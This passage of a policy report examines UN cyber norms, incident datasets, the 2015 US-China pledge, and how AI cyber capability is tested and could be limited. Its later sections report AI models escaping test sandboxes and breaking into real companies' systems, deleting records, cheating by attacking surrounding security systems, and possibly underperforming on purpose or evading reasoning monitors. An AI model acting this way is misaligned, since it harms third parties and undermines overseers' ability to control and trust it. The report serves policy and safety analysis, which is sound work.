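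| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | Water released for hours | Pro-Russian hackers | No |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Equipment damaged, no customers cut off | Russia | No |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Blackout, partly from physical damage | United States | During a military raid |
| US industrial controllers, from March 2026 | Disruption and financial loss | Hackers affiliated with Iran | Yes |
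| US water systems, July–August 2026 | Manual operation, notices to boil water | Iran suspected | Yes |
| US power companies and agencies, disrupted August 2026 | A campaign lasting years | China | No |

Most of the disruptive attacks in the table took place during an armed conflict. This fits the American view that the norms restrain states in peacetime, but the pattern would be the same without norms, because states have more reason to sabotage an enemy than a trading partner. The peacetime cases are harder to reconcile with that view. They include an earlier CyberAv3ngers campaign that compromised at least 75 devices. It began in November 2023, more than two years before the United States and Iran went to war.

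### Ransomware gangs and their hosts

Norm (c) concerns what a state lets others do from its territory. If it covers ransomware gangs, its record is hard to defend. The Record's *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official* reported in early 2024 that ransomware originating in Russia had become increasingly profitable since 2021, while Russian police did little about it. Rottinger and colleagues also describe Russia as a haven for cybercriminals.

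Russia has shown that it can act against hacking gangs on its territory when it wants to. In May 2021 a gang thought to be based there attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, and the company shut its pipeline for several days. President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors that he said should be off limits to cyberattacks. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of another gang, REvil, and said it had acted at American request. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and cooperation collapsed. In 2025 a Russian court convicted four of the accused but released them because they had already served their time.

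The arrests suggest that direct pressure from President Biden achieved more, for a while, than the norm had on its own. The norm may have helped a little, since Biden could ask for something Russia had already accepted in principle. The arrests also make it harder for Russia to claim that it can't find such people.

Holding a host state responsible for a particular attack is still difficult. Rottinger and colleagues recorded 41 ransomware attacks in EU countries in 2025. Public statements linked 23 of them to a named gang, but most did not identify where the gang was based. The gangs also use services in many countries. When the United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian company that hosted criminals' servers, it also sanctioned a British front company that rented internet addresses to the criminals. The case shows that criminal infrastructure can operate in states that want to obey the norm,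 since Britain presumably did not knowingly tolerate the front company.

### What the datasets count

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is a research project led by Heidelberg University that records politically relevant cyber operations. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. The table gives figures from Rottinger and colleagues for the two most recent full years.

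| EuRepoC count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations against targets in the EU | 211 | 179 |
| EU targets affected by those operations | 357 | 388 |
| Operations against targets elsewhere | 583 | 480 |
| Incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the EU | 115 | 87 |
| EU operations at the two highest levels of intensity | 18 | 11 |

On these figures, attacks on critical infrastructure in the EU fell faster than attacks overall, so their share of the total dropped from about 55% to 49%. This is roughly consistent with a norm protecting infrastructure, but the figures cover only two years, both long after 2015, and many of the attackers were criminals or unknown. A proper comparison would count only operations by states and cover the years before and after the agreement.

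The more recent counts also fell. Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, recorded 224 operations worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, well above the quarterly average of 186. The number fell to 207 in the next quarter, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* for that period, and then to 187 and 162 in the first two quarters of 2026. The Iran war had a delayed effect. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (2026) for the first quarter found no measurable change in operations against the United States, but the second-quarter briefing found that attacks on American critical infrastructure, the conduct norm (f) is meant to prevent, had increased even as the worldwide total fell.

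All these numbers depend on how researchers choose incidents. Since March 2023 EuRepoC has included attacks on critical infrastructure even when neither the attacker nor the victim is political, which Bund and colleagues say partly explains the higher counts since then. A comparison of 2015 with 2025 that ignored this change would overstate the increase. EuRepoC's codebook (2023) also excludes foiled attacks unless the intruders got into the network, so better defences against entry can lower the count even if attackers behave no differently.

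Chinese operations are especially hard to count. Rottinger and colleagues attribute 34 operations in 2025 to China, only four of which targeted EU states. They say China may have been holding back in Europe, but note that one Chinese campaign may reach a huge number of organisations through a single software flaw and still count as one operation. By this measure, Russian activists who briefly knock out a series of websites can appear much more active.

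The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset covers 2000 to 2020, which allows a comparison of the years before and after 2015. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) records 429 incidents between pairs of rival states, such as the United States and Iran. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* recommends the data for studying how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea behave. The focus on governments suits a test of norms for governments, but the data leave out criminal gangs and attacks between states that are not rivals, and they end before the 2022 attack on Viasat.

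The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tracks publicly known cyber operations since 2005 that states are suspected of sponsoring. Its entries depend on public reports, many of them from Western security companies, which have more customers in the West than in countries such as Iran and less reason to expose Western intelligence agencies. The tracker therefore probably covers attacks on Western countries more fully than attacks by them.

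Depp's *In Cyberspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms*, a paper for the Observer Research Foundation America, reports that 34 states have carried out cyber operations since 2005 and that only about 12% of attempts were destructive. Most were espionage or minor disruption. Spying is often more useful to a government than destruction, so the low share of destructive attempts cannot be used to tell whether the norms had any influence.

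### The 2015 pledge between the United States and China

Outsiders counted the effects of a bilateral agreement between the United States and China more closely than those of any of the eleven norms. On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The pledge covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, and applied to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

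The last condition kept most espionage outside the pledge. Earlier that year the United States had discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the personnel records of about 22 million people from a government agency. The pledge would not have forbidden this, because the records were useful to spies but not to companies. A fighter jet's design was a harder case, since it could help both an air force and a manufacturer. The two governments also agreed to hold regular talks on cybercrime and set up a hotline. Britain obtained a similar promise from China in October, and the G20 countries endorsed the principle in November.

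The first evidence was discouraging. The security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day. CrowdStrike blocked the intrusions, so it had to infer from the choice of victims that the purpose was commercial theft. An operation already under way might also have taken time to stop.

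In June 2016 the security company FireEye published a study of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye had found 262 break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations. The number of networks in which the groups were active fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, a drop that is hard to dismiss as an accident of detection.

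But most of the decline came before the pledge. FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and officials later told *The Washington Post* that China's military had reduced its commercial theft after the charges. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which gave him reasons to stop officers from hacking for private profit. In the weeks before the visit, the United States was openly considering sanctions on Chinese companies.

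FireEye pointed to a mixture of these causes. The pledge may have confirmed a change that China had already begun, and perhaps made it harder to reverse for a while. The pledge and the threatened sanctions were part of the same bargain, so it makes little sense to ask what the pledge would have achieved without the threat.

FireEye's count was also an imperfect measure of compliance because it included break-ins of every kind, while the pledge covered only theft meant to help companies. Chinese hackers could have kept the pledge while breaking into more government networks, or violated it with fewer, better-chosen intrusions. Some commercial hacking probably moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were more careful. A security company can count only the break-ins it finds, so their greater care would have lowered the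 count even if they broke into just as many networks.

The pledge had broken down by 2018. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security company with stealing business secrets from victims including Siemens, in a campaign they said lasted until May of that year. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. In December 2018 the United States charged two more men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, over a campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. According to the charges, that campaign had begun by 2014 and continued through the years when the pledge seemed to be working. China denied the allegations.

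By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to lose from another quarrel. Depp counts the ban on commercial theft as a norm that did not succeed in the long term. The history suggests that a rule of conduct can accompany a real change in behaviour when the rule is narrow, the parties agree on it directly, and the victim has a credible penalty ready. The eleven norms only occasionally meet these conditions.

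### How the European Union applies the norms

Governments can also carry out the norms at home, by writing laws and setting up emergency response teams. In *A UN Effect?*, Pawlak (2026) looked for EU laws, policies and institutions that serve the aims of each of the eleven norms. He found 55, along with projects that help other countries.

Pawlak's examples for norm (b), on assessing incidents, include the duty of organisations in 18 sectors to report significant incidents. EU law also requires every member state to have at least one national response team, and the teams exchange information through a common network. These measures are useful and have legal force, which the norms lack. Pawlak finds implementation most robust where EU law defines duties and gives somebody the power to enforce them.

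Pawlak's study can't answer the question in its title, whether the UN norms have shaped what the EU does, because he counts any measure that fits a norm's aims, whether or not anyone adopted it because of the norm. He also finds that EU measures rarely mention the UN framework. The European Commission proposed the first EU-wide cybersecurity law in 2013, two years before the norms existed. Pawlak allows for this sequence, which he calls alignment. States that helped to write the norms may have based them on their existing practice, in which case the law matches the norm because the law influenced it.

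He also finds that the EU has put positive commitments into practice more readily than prohibitions. This is partly because restraint leaves little to count. A decision not to attack a foreign power station, unlike a directive on reporting incidents, produces no public document. The study also excludes measures by individual member states, although national governments, not the EU, run intelligence services and military hacking units. It therefore offers good evidence about defence but almost none about whether European states obey norm (f) abroad.

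The EU is also likely to be a favourable case, since Pawlak thinks it probably has one of the most mature systems in the world for carrying out the norms. Yet no member state has published a full account of how it applies all eleven. Czechia is the only UN member to have published its answers to UNIDIR's survey on the subject. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted a checklist in 2025, and the African Union is working on guidelines.

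European governments have been slower to condemn breaches together than to regulate their own companies. Since 2017 they have had a common procedure for diplomatic responses to cyberattacks, but each state decides for itself whom to blame, and the EU can assign blame only if all of them agree. In 2025 Rottinger and colleagues found no joint attribution of a specific incident that targeted an EU country, compared with five for incidents elsewhere. Denmark acted on its own when it blamed Russia for attacks on Danish organisations, nine days after other countries had issued a joint warning about the same groups. The collective accusation over the Polish attacks in July 2026 was therefore a change from the year before.

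### Whether the norms have worked

Liesyl Franz, then a senior cyber official at the US State Department, told The Record in early 2024 that the norms were serving their purpose. She argued that they describe the behaviour states can expect, so that governments can "call it out" when a state falls short, and that they were not designed as an enforcement system. The European Union did this in 2021, when it declared that the hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world contradicted norms endorsed by all UN members. Franz also valued the norms that encourage states to help victims.

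Her view has some support if the norms are judged by whether governments condemn violations. Accusations now come faster and from more countries than they did after the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, and a common text makes it easier for governments to agree on what to say. She also made the stronger claim that joint accusations seemed to have had "at least some effect", but she did not immediately say what it was. The Record suggested that they had affected Chinese rhetoric, since Chinese officials had begun to accuse the United States of breaking international rules. That is weak evidence of restraint, because a government can use the language of the norms to attack its critics without changing its own operations.

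Devanny (2025), a lecturer at King's College London, was much harsher in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published as his personal view. He wrote that at best the norms state the obvious. At worst the norms, especially the three prohibitions, seem "so routinely flouted as to undermine confidence" in the whole process. He observed that cybercrime and pre-positioning had both become worse since 2015, and that publicly blaming states did not seem to deter them. He thought that sheltering criminals had done little damage to Russia's reputation.

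Devanny's explanation for the failure is more persuasive than his evidence of its extent. Diplomats negotiate the norms, while armies and intelligence agencies run the operations and may never have accepted the limits. But pre-positioning does not breach norm (f), so its growth shows that the norm is too narrow, not that states ignore it. The word "routinely" also implies a rate, and nobody knows how many opportunities for sabotage governments have declined. The evidence does show that several states have been willing to attack infrastructure, some of them repeatedly, and that none has faced consequences severe enough to make it stop.

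He considers training and equipping weaker states the greatest practical achievement of cyber diplomacy, though he worries about cuts to American and British aid. To change the behaviour of the worst offenders, he would rely more on compulsion and on joint operations against the attackers.

Depp argues that the real norms are whatever states repeatedly do. On his account, governments used cyber operations because they found them cheap, useful and hard to prevent, and constant low-level conflict became normal. He compares this with armed drones, which the United States began to use because they were valuable and then justified with legal arguments that influenced other countries. The UN talks made progress by avoiding the most contentious subject, military operations. He thinks agreements can reinforce an existing consensus but cannot create one.

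Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Depp noted that most water plants and banks had escaped serious cyberattack and that an attack on the power supply had failed. He predicted that if states spared infrastructure in future wars, they would do so because such attacks had proved to have little military value. Later events support his doubts about the UN text more than his hope of restraint. Russia later combined power cuts with missile strikes, and hackers linked to Iran have attacked water systems because the United States and Iran were at war. States may keep using a weapon of modest value if it is cheap and frightens people.

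However, his theory does not easily explain secrecy. If attacks on infrastructure had become fully normal, governments would have little reason to deny them, yet Russia, China and Iran usually do. In 1986 the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state which breaks a rule but appeals to an exception confirms the rule instead of weakening it. Denials may work similarly, because a state that denies an attack implies that the attack would have been wrong. States may also deny attacks simply out of prudence, since secrecy protects an attacker's access and makes retaliation harder to justify.

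Trump's remark about Caracas is therefore a bad sign for the norm, whatever caused the blackout. RUSI notes that governments rarely disclose such operations, let alone boast about them. If presidents claim credit for cutting a city's power and other governments do not object, that will be stronger evidence for Depp's view than any number of secret attacks.

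## Whether AI cyber capability can be measured

AI models are easier to test for cyber capability than human hackers are. Writers who argued that cyber capability has no unit were thinking of human hackers and their exploits. A team of hackers knows the way into a practice network after attacking it once, and some of its members will have left by the next year. A tester can run the same AI model against the same network a dozen times, starting each run with no record of the earlier ones, and then give a competing model the same task. Other testers could reproduce the results, but it is less clear that governments could base a limit on them.

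### How a range test works

Testers use a cyber range, a simulated network, to see how far an attacker can get. They choose the computers and defences, the attacker's starting access, and what counts as success. They also set a budget, usually in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). The model works through a harness, software that passes its commands to the network and returns the results. After several attempts, the testers calculate how often the model succeeded and how much of the budget a success used.

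The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate groups of Windows computers for corporate work, management and research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine.

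Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a username or password for the company's systems. To succeed, it had to recover the administrator's password hash for the research computers. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an intruder can often log in with the hash alone. The institute told the models only the goal. It had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

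### The results of April and December 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a technical fault cut short its twelfth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, though the institute thinks more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped it.

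GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. When a model sometimes fails, the cost of a success includes the failed attempts. A model that succeeds three times in ten, for example, needs more than three attempts on average for each success. Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so the median is a fair guide to the cost of a break-in on this network. But the dollar figure also depends on OpenAI's prices, which the company could halve without changing the model.

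Several conditions made attacking Zero Energy easier than attacking a real company's network. The institute tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse much hacking work. No security staff watched for intruders, and no human or AI responded to them. The institute also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines.

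A mistake in the router's settings let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The institute therefore treats the runs as if the intruder already had a foothold, and plans to test attackers with and without a foothold separately in the next version. The result is better evidence that the models can move through a hardened network than that they can enter one from outside.

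Other features may have made the range harder. It had no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old systems, both of which give intruders extra ways in.

In April the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, and that it averaged 22 steps across ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

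| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened |
| Planted weakness | Yes | No |
| Successful attempts | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Tokens per attempt | Up to 100 million | Median of 73.1 million |
| Active defenders | None | None |

The two results cannot be compared on one scale, because the institute cannot say how much harder Zero Energy is. But the range was difficult for a recent model, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed it.

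Small numbers of attempts also leave much uncertainty. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten, but chance could easily produce a rise from three to six. More runs would fix this, and at a few hundred dollars each they are cheap by the standards of arms control.

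### One model, five scores

Uncertainty about the conditions of a test is harder to remove. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model with basic tools completes each step 80% of the time. If it gets one try at each step, it has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of finishing the whole attack.

Doubling the budget might let the model try each step twice. The chance of failing both tries is 4%, so it would finish the attack 66% of the time. A better harness might instead raise the model's success rate on a single try to 95%. Defenders might also have a 10% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and throwing it out.

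| Conditions | Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tools, one try | 80% | 11% |
| Basic tools, two tries | 96% | 66% |
| Better tools, one try | 95% | 60% |
| Better tools, two tries | 99.75% | 98% |
| Better tools, two tries, active defenders | 89.8% | 34% |

The model is the same in every row, but a treaty that banned any model with a success rate above 50% would permit it in the first and last rows and ban it in the other three. The example also favors the attacker, because it assumes that a second try is no more likely to alert the defenders than the first. On a network that staff are monitoring, making many attempts could make the model easier to catch.

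Real tests show the same sensitivity. Mythos Preview kept completing more steps as its token budget rose towards 100 million, and the institute expected further gains beyond that. Tools can matter even more. The American consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each got through an intrusion without supporting software, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. The model in 15th place matched the leader once the firm gave it an attack harness, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*.

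Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that evaluators should assess the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber services and has an interest in alarming its readers, but the report's own result supports this conclusion.

### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

AI companies also turn test results into ratings. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "High" level for cybersecurity and a "Critical" level above it. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

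- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help.
- It can invent a new attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish when told only the general aim.

OpenAI judges a model's cyber capability by weighing public and private benchmarks together with expert assessments, rather than by a single score. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach that level. In the expert tests, Astra had built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating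 system to give an ordinary user full control.

Words like "hardened" and "many" leave room for disagreement. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The AI Security Institute later judged that Zero Energy supported OpenAI's rating, because the models had met the second condition. The testers used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", so both findings could be right.

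OpenAI also has an interest in how its own models are rated. Critical status requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development to build them, so it has a reason to rate models lower. But a reputation for dangerous ability attracts attention, which is a reason to rate them higher. Anthropic was suspected of seeking such attention when it called Mythos Preview a major advance and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records.

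Ratings are also too coarse to compare models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, although the newer model broke into Zero Energy for about two-fifths of the cost. According to Thesis9, OpenAI gives the same rating to GPT-6.2 Sol, a model from its cheaper line.

### Five conditions for an international limit

Range scores and ratings are useful to a company that is deciding how to release a model. An international limit demands more of a metric, because the parties distrust each other and some would gain by cheating. A suitable metric would have to meet five conditions:

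1. It predicts the effects of real attacks.
2. It lets one state compare itself with another.
3. It stays valid as methods improve.
4. It resists deliberate underperformance.
5. A rival can check it.

### Whether scores predict real attacks

Skill in tests carries over to real networks at least some of the time. According to Booz Allen, an AI model escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and used flaws it had discovered itself to break into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. But Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models that reached outside systems during tests last summer used basic methods such as exposed passwords. A model can use methods like these without scoring high on a hardened range.

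Harm has not closely followed the best scores either. In early November, software makers were fixing unusually many flaws, but experts had seen no matching rise in attacks that exploited them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to exploit weaknesses that were not new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The amount of harm therefore seems to depend on how many attackers adopt an adequate tool as well as on what the best model can do.

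Ranges without defenders leave out another large influence on the result. In 2026 CISA sent red teams, specialists who attack an organisation with its permission, against two critical infrastructure operators. The red teams gained control of the central Windows domain at both, but only one operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). A range with no staff would give both organisations the same score.

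Irregular's figures suggest that testing on undefended ranges exaggerates recent progress, because the skills that improved most are those that help most on such ranges. On individual tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% at evading detection, up from 51%.

The goal of the test matters too. A model solved Zero Energy by obtaining a password hash, which is very different from stopping a water plant. The institute has a range with industrial equipment, called Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with the machinery. A later version also completed that range, according to The Decoder. Scores on such ranges would be more relevant to norm (f), but they would not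 show whether staff at a real plant could recover as quickly as those at the plant in Poland did.

### Comparing one state with another

Booz Allen's ranking shows that testers can compare models from rival countries. The company put nine American and nine Chinese models through the same intrusion test and scored them on network records instead of the models' own reports. Nobody has compared two governments' collections of exploits in a similar way, because governments keep those secret.

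But a ranking of models doesn't show which states are most capable. Booz Allen could test only the models it could obtain, and a government may have better ones. If a harness can lift a model from 15th place to first, a state with good engineers and a mediocre model may be more dangerous than one with a better model but weaker engineers. A model that anyone can download also adds to every state's capability at once. Booz Allen has already revised its ranking in an addendum after testing newer models, so a government that relied on the first edition would have outdated information within months.

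The institute's results are not yet enough even to compare companies, because it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other developers' models later.

### Tests that wear out

The institute needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. The institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Once every new model succeeds every time, the success rate can no longer be used to compare them, though time and cost still can.

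Models may also score well because they have already seen a test's answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that material from the test had reached the model in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may have been harder, but a treaty that relied on the old test would have accepted the 100% as a valid measure of capability.

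A cyber range that every new model solves can still separate models above a capability ceiling from those below it, even though it can no longer rank the new models. A more serious problem is that a model's score can rise after the test, because its developer, or anyone else who can run it, may write a better harness or pay for a bigger budget. A model that passed inspection in January could exceed the limit in June without any change to the model itself. The parties would have to retest old models whenever tools improved, and agree on which tools to use.

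### Models that score low on purpose

AI companies often want a high score on tests of cyber capability, but a state under a treaty limiting that capability would want a low one and might cheat to get it. Volkswagen did this with emissions tests. It fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Regulators exposed the software in 2015.

An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to refuse or fail hacking tasks unless it received a secret instruction. Ordinary safeguards already affect test results. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who knew only those figures might wrongly conclude that GPT-6 Astra was the less capable model. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra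 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute avoided this problem by testing with the safeguards disabled.

A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge, if it recognised the test and had a reason to do badly. One defence is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. That defence has weakened. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI found a substantial decline in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning to detect problems.

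High scores are more trustworthy than low ones, provided that testers rule out leaked answers and cheating. A model that recovers the right password hash from a properly monitored network has shown that it can do so. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol very hard tasks without its usual safeguards, however, the model tried to cheat in 56% of tests by breaking into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task.

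A failure proves much less than a success, because the model may have lacked time or tools, or may not have tried. The institute therefore describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A treaty that capped capability would need evidence that a model can do no more than the limit allows.

### Checking a rival's model

The British institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the safeguards off, because OpenAI cooperated. The United States and China have no public arrangement for similar access to each other's unreleased models. They can test each other's public models, as Booz Allen did, and can examine downloadable ones as closely as they like. This makes models easier to measure than exploits, which lose their value when a rival sees them, but it does not help with a model that an intelligence agency keeps to itself.

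Inspecting a model's cyber capability would be difficult even if the inspected state cooperated. During OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit. An inspector from a rival state who watched such a test would learn about flaws that the rival could use in its own attacks. The inspected state would also have to prove that the tested model was the one its hackers use and that it had no better one. Inspectors could more easily check how much computing power was used to train a model, but that is only a rough indicator of how well the model can attack a network.

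The rival would also want to see the test to check that it was fair. But a state that knows the test in advance can prepare its model to fail it. A neutral laboratory might keep the test range secret from both sides and change it for each inspection. The two governments would have to agree on who ran the laboratory, which could be difficult because they distrust each other.

### A model, its operators and a state

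Testers can now partly measure the cyber capability of a single model. They can establish that it carried out a particular attack under stated conditions, how often the attack succeeded and what it cost. These results can show that the model is at least that dangerous, and a government could use them to require safeguards. They do not establish the most the model could do, or provide a unit of capability that means the same thing on every network.

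Measurement becomes much less certain when a person operates the model. The institute did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, but it noted that a person steering them could improve the results. Researchers could learn how much a model helps a typical novice or expert by giving people of different skill the same task, with and without the model. But a rival government would want to know how much it helps a particular military unit, whose people, tools and budget are secret.

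The original premise still holds almost entirely for states. A state's capability includes access it has already gained, knowledge of its targets and models it has not disclosed, and range tests cover none of these. AI also makes the size of a state's cyber forces, one of the few proxies governments might have exchanged, a less reliable measure of capability. A thousand runs like those against Zero Energy, at $168 each, would cost $168,000, about a year's pay for one or two experienced specialists. A small unit with enough computing power could therefore attempt far more than other governments would expect from its headcount.

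## Applying the norms to operations carried out by AI

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. A military unit can tell an agent to get into a foreign network and let it choose the machines, passwords and software flaws. When experts agreed the eleven UN norms in 2015, people made almost all of those choices, and the norms that forbid conduct depend on what those people knew or intended. Norm (c), on the use of a state's territory, refers to what the state knows, and norm (f), on critical infrastructure, refers to what it intends. An agent can damage a power grid without anyone choosing the target or the method.

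### Norms that name no technology

Norm (f) applies regardless of the attacker's tools. A state that unlawfully and deliberately cuts off a city's water violates the norm whether it uses hackers, malware or an AI agent. Switzerland made a similar argument at the July 2026 session of the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on ICT security. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, it saw no need for new voluntary norms on AI, because states did not write the current eleven with one technology in mind and can apply most of them to AI. Lawyers reason similarly about binding rules. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* describes international law as "technologically neutral", meaning that the same rules bind states whatever technology they use.

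In their 2025 report to the United Nations, states noted that technologies are "neutral in and of themselves" and, in the same paragraph, that AI models have lowered the barriers to malicious activity, for example by generating malware. A neutral technology can still change how many people are able to break a rule and how easily others catch them. Switzerland's argument therefore shows that the norms cover AI operations, but not that they will work as well for those operations as for others.

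*The evolving road from dial ups to qubits*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that governing the link between AI and ICT security "does not clearly fit" the UN framework. It recommends further discussion, including in the Global Mechanism.

### The test incidents of 2026

AI companies have already produced hard cases by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal in such tests, and their instructions did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

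| Model | What it did | What its written reasoning showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | It kept calling the internet a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | It took the internet for a replica, and stopped when it recognised the mistake |
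| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognised a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |

Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. It attributed their actions to recklessness and to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

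Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

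None of these company tests clearly breached the norms, because no government is known to have ordered or supported the intrusions. A British case comes closer to a breach. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident on 4 August from its own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

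The institute is part of the British government, so the test was the state's own conduct. Norm (f) does not cover unauthorised access that neither damages nor impairs critical infrastructure. But if a model in such a test had shut down a foreign hospital, Britain could not have blamed a private company's software. It could only have argued that it never meant to harm the hospital.

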